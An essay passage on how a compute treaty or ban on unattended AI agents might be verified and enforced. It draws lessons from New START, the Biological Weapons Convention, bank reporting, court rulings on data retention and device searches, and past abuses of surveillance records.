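New START allowed a modest amount of inspection for two arsenals that could destroy most large cities. The United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year, compared with 28 short-notice inspections under the earlier START I treaty, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Both made all 18 in 2011. They had also exchanged more than 2,300 notifications by May 2012, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

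But New START depended on both governments continuing to cooperate. They halted inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. NTI's *The End of New START* reports that the United States detected no Russian breakout from the central limits but could no longer confirm the number of warheads. In January 2025, the State Department said that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during 2024 (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). The treaty expired in February 2026, and six months later nothing had replaced it (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

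A compute treaty would probably fail in the same order. After inspectors left, other countries could still watch large data centres by satellite, but they would soon lose track of what ran inside. Obstacles other than verification can also prevent a treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first want a deal, and China has refused to join nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It could refuse a compute cap for a similar reason if it had fewer chips.

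### The biological weapons treaty

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, whether work is banned depends more on its purpose than on the substance involved. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. Members have no right to inspect each other's laboratories. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992.

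From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits wouldn't catch cheats, because so much of the equipment had legitimate uses, and that they would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. The talks collapsed without American support. In 2022, members set up a working group to find ways to strengthen the treaty.

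An autonomy ban would be similarly hard to verify, since inspectors would have to establish whether anyone was supervising an ordinary model doing ordinary work. Such a ban might still have some value. Many countries never built biological weapons, and the treaty may have helped make them disreputable. But businesses have little reason to see unattended agents as disreputable, so they would probably be less willing to obey a ban without inspections.

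### What banks report

Banks monitor far more people than weapons inspectors do. American banks and other financial firms must tell the Treasury about cash transactions above $10,000 and anything they consider suspicious. In the 2023 financial year they filed about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity, or about 12,600 suspicious activity reports a day. A bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them.

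Few of these reports seem to prompt an inquiry by themselves. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports of suspicious activity in one year. At the institutions that tracked follow-ups, investigators followed up on a median of 4% of reports. At that rate, all 640,000 reports would have led to about 26,000 inquiries, or about one for every 600 alerts.

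The survey isn't neutral, because banks want less paperwork. A report can also be useful years later without anyone contacting the bank. The tax authority's criminal investigators found that more than four-fifths of the cases they recommended for prosecution in the early 2020s had a main subject named in bank reports. But anyone who handles a lot of cash will appear in them, so this is weaker evidence of their usefulness than it seems. The reports are probably most useful when investigators already have a suspect.

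Penalties encourage banks to report too much. A bank risks little by filing a needless report but can be penalized heavily for failures in its monitoring, over which TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion. Inference providers under similar rules would report anything doubtful, even if that meant more false alarms.

| | New START | Biological weapons treaty | American bank reports |
|---|---|---|---|
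| What outsiders see | Missiles, and the number of covered warheads | Nothing by right | Names, amounts and the reason for suspicion |
| Volume | 18 inspections a year by each side | None | 4.6 million suspicion reports in a year |
| Result | Counts that both sides trusted until inspections stopped | Years of large-scale Soviet cheating | Useful background on suspects, and many reports on innocent people |

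### Keeping records on everyone

A government that required AI companies to keep logs would have to satisfy the courts. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep metadata on all their customers for six months to two years. The court held that keeping the records interfered with people's rights even if no official ever looked at them. In 2016 it ruled that member states also couldn't require general retention of traffic and location data to fight crime.

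The court has since allowed exceptions. In 2020 it accepted general retention for a limited period when a country faces a real and serious threat to national security, whether present or foreseeable. It also allowed companies to keep internet addresses to help fight serious crime. In 2024 it extended this to lesser offences, provided the company stores the addresses in a way that prevents them from revealing details of someone's private life.

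These rulings pose a problem for sealed logs that investigators open only after an incident. Keeping every customer's log for two years would look like general retention, and sealing the logs would only partly address the objection. It isn't settled whether the rulings cover companies that run models, but in 2022 the court used similar reasoning when it refused to let governments keep every airline passenger's records for five years. A rule limited to agents that can make large payments or control important equipment would have a better chance of being upheld.

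American law restricts how the government obtains records more than it restricts keeping them. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional expectation of privacy in records they hand to a bank. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this principle. The police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant, and the court ruled five to four that they needed one. It called the decision narrow and did not overrule the bank cases.

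An agent's log reveals more about someone's life than a list of payments, so after *Carpenter* a court would probably require a warrant for a named customer's log. A law that made providers search all their customers' logs might fail because courts could treat those searches as government searches, which generally need a warrant. American companies must report images of child abuse that they find, but the law doesn't require them to look for them, and adding that requirement could raise the same problem.

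A chip register is easier to defend in court, though chip owners would have some rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that police couldn't demand a hotel's guest register without first giving the hotel a chance to object before a neutral official. Surprise inspections of chip owners might need a warrant unless the courts added AI computing to the few industries, such as mining and gun dealing, that get less protection from searches.

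### Searching homes and phones

The law protects large sites much less than homes. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed the government to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. In 2001 it ruled that police needed a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house where they suspected someone was growing cannabis under lamps. Inspectors could therefore look for the heat of a data centre without a warrant, but not for the heat of a gaming computer in a bedroom. The court has also required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, and an order to search everyone's computer would be much harder to justify.

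The nearest precedent for searching everyone's computer is the dispute over scanning private messages. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to look for child abuse material. On encrypted services, this would in practice mean scanning messages on the user's phone before encryption. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to protect encrypted messages and to allow only targeted orders. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position but wanted to let companies scan voluntarily. The temporary exemption from privacy law that permitted voluntary scanning was due to expire in April 2026, and negotiations continued into that year.

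In 2021 Apple announced software that would compare photos on a customer's iPhone with fingerprints of known abuse images before uploading them. Critics warned that governments could demand that Apple check for other images too, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that Russia couldn't force the messaging service Telegram to weaken its encryption, because this would affect all its users.

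These disputes concerned material that almost everyone agrees is terrible, and some of it can be detected by matching the digital fingerprints of known files. Software that detects unattended agents would have to interpret what programs were doing, and it would enforce a rule that many people would consider unnecessary. Legislators who wouldn't order phone scanning to protect children are unlikely to order it to stop AI agents from doing bookkeeping overnight.

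| Record or search | Main legal obstacle | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Owners' right to contest inspections | Mostly lawful, at least for large clusters |
| Provider logs | EU limits on general retention, American warrants | Lawful if targeted, doubtful for all customers |
| Home computers | Protection of the home and of private messages | Lawful for named suspects, very unlikely for everyone |

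### What a government could do with the records

A dishonest official could use a chip register to tip off a company about a competitor's expansion, or to harass a critic's company with inspections. Monitoring training runs would reveal more, particularly under MIRI's draft, because inspectors would read unpublished code and learn what researchers planned to try next. Some inspectors could also be spies, as happened in Iraq.

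Provider logs would be more useful for suppressing dissent than records of training compute. A journalist may use an agent to sort leaked documents, and an opposition party may use one to draft its campaign and keep its donor list. An official checking the logs for agents working unattended would see all of this, and could use the same software to search for protesters' names. Monitoring home computers would also expose whatever people had deliberately kept from the providers.

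Officials have misused even simple lists. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped it remove them from their homes. Those records were dangerous because they identified a vulnerable group. A list of companies with more than sixteen H100s doesn't do that, but a register of everyone with a powerful gaming card would be closer to a list of private individuals.

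Some evidence supports the usual reply that courts, narrow access and deletion rules can prevent such abuse. American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies, including their correspondence with Americans. In an opinion published in 2023, the court that oversees this programme described some 278,000 improper FBI searches of the data. Some searches concerned people arrested at protests after the murder of George Floyd, and one covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI tightened its rules, and its searches for information about Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. The safeguards therefore worked, but only after reviewers examined the FBI's search records and found years of violations.

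Courts can also be too slow. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers against protesters who had blocked streets and border crossings with trucks, and banks froze more than 200 accounts. In January 2024 a federal court ruled that using those powers had been unlawful. Banks had unfrozen the accounts long before, so the ruling mainly helps future protesters.

Access rules can't undo a leak. In 2020 news organisations published findings from more than 2,100 secret bank reports that a US Treasury official had passed to a journalist. The leak served the public by exposing serious failings at large banks, but it also showed that one insider could release reports that the law forbids banks to discuss with their own customers. A leaked chip register would embarrass some companies, whereas leaked ag ​logs could expose the clients of every bookkeeper whose work they recorded.

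Legislators can also change a deletion rule when it becomes inconvenient. In January 2022 the EU's data protection supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete personal data it had held for more than six months without establishing a link to crime. A new law, in force by the end of June, allowed Europol to keep using much of that data.
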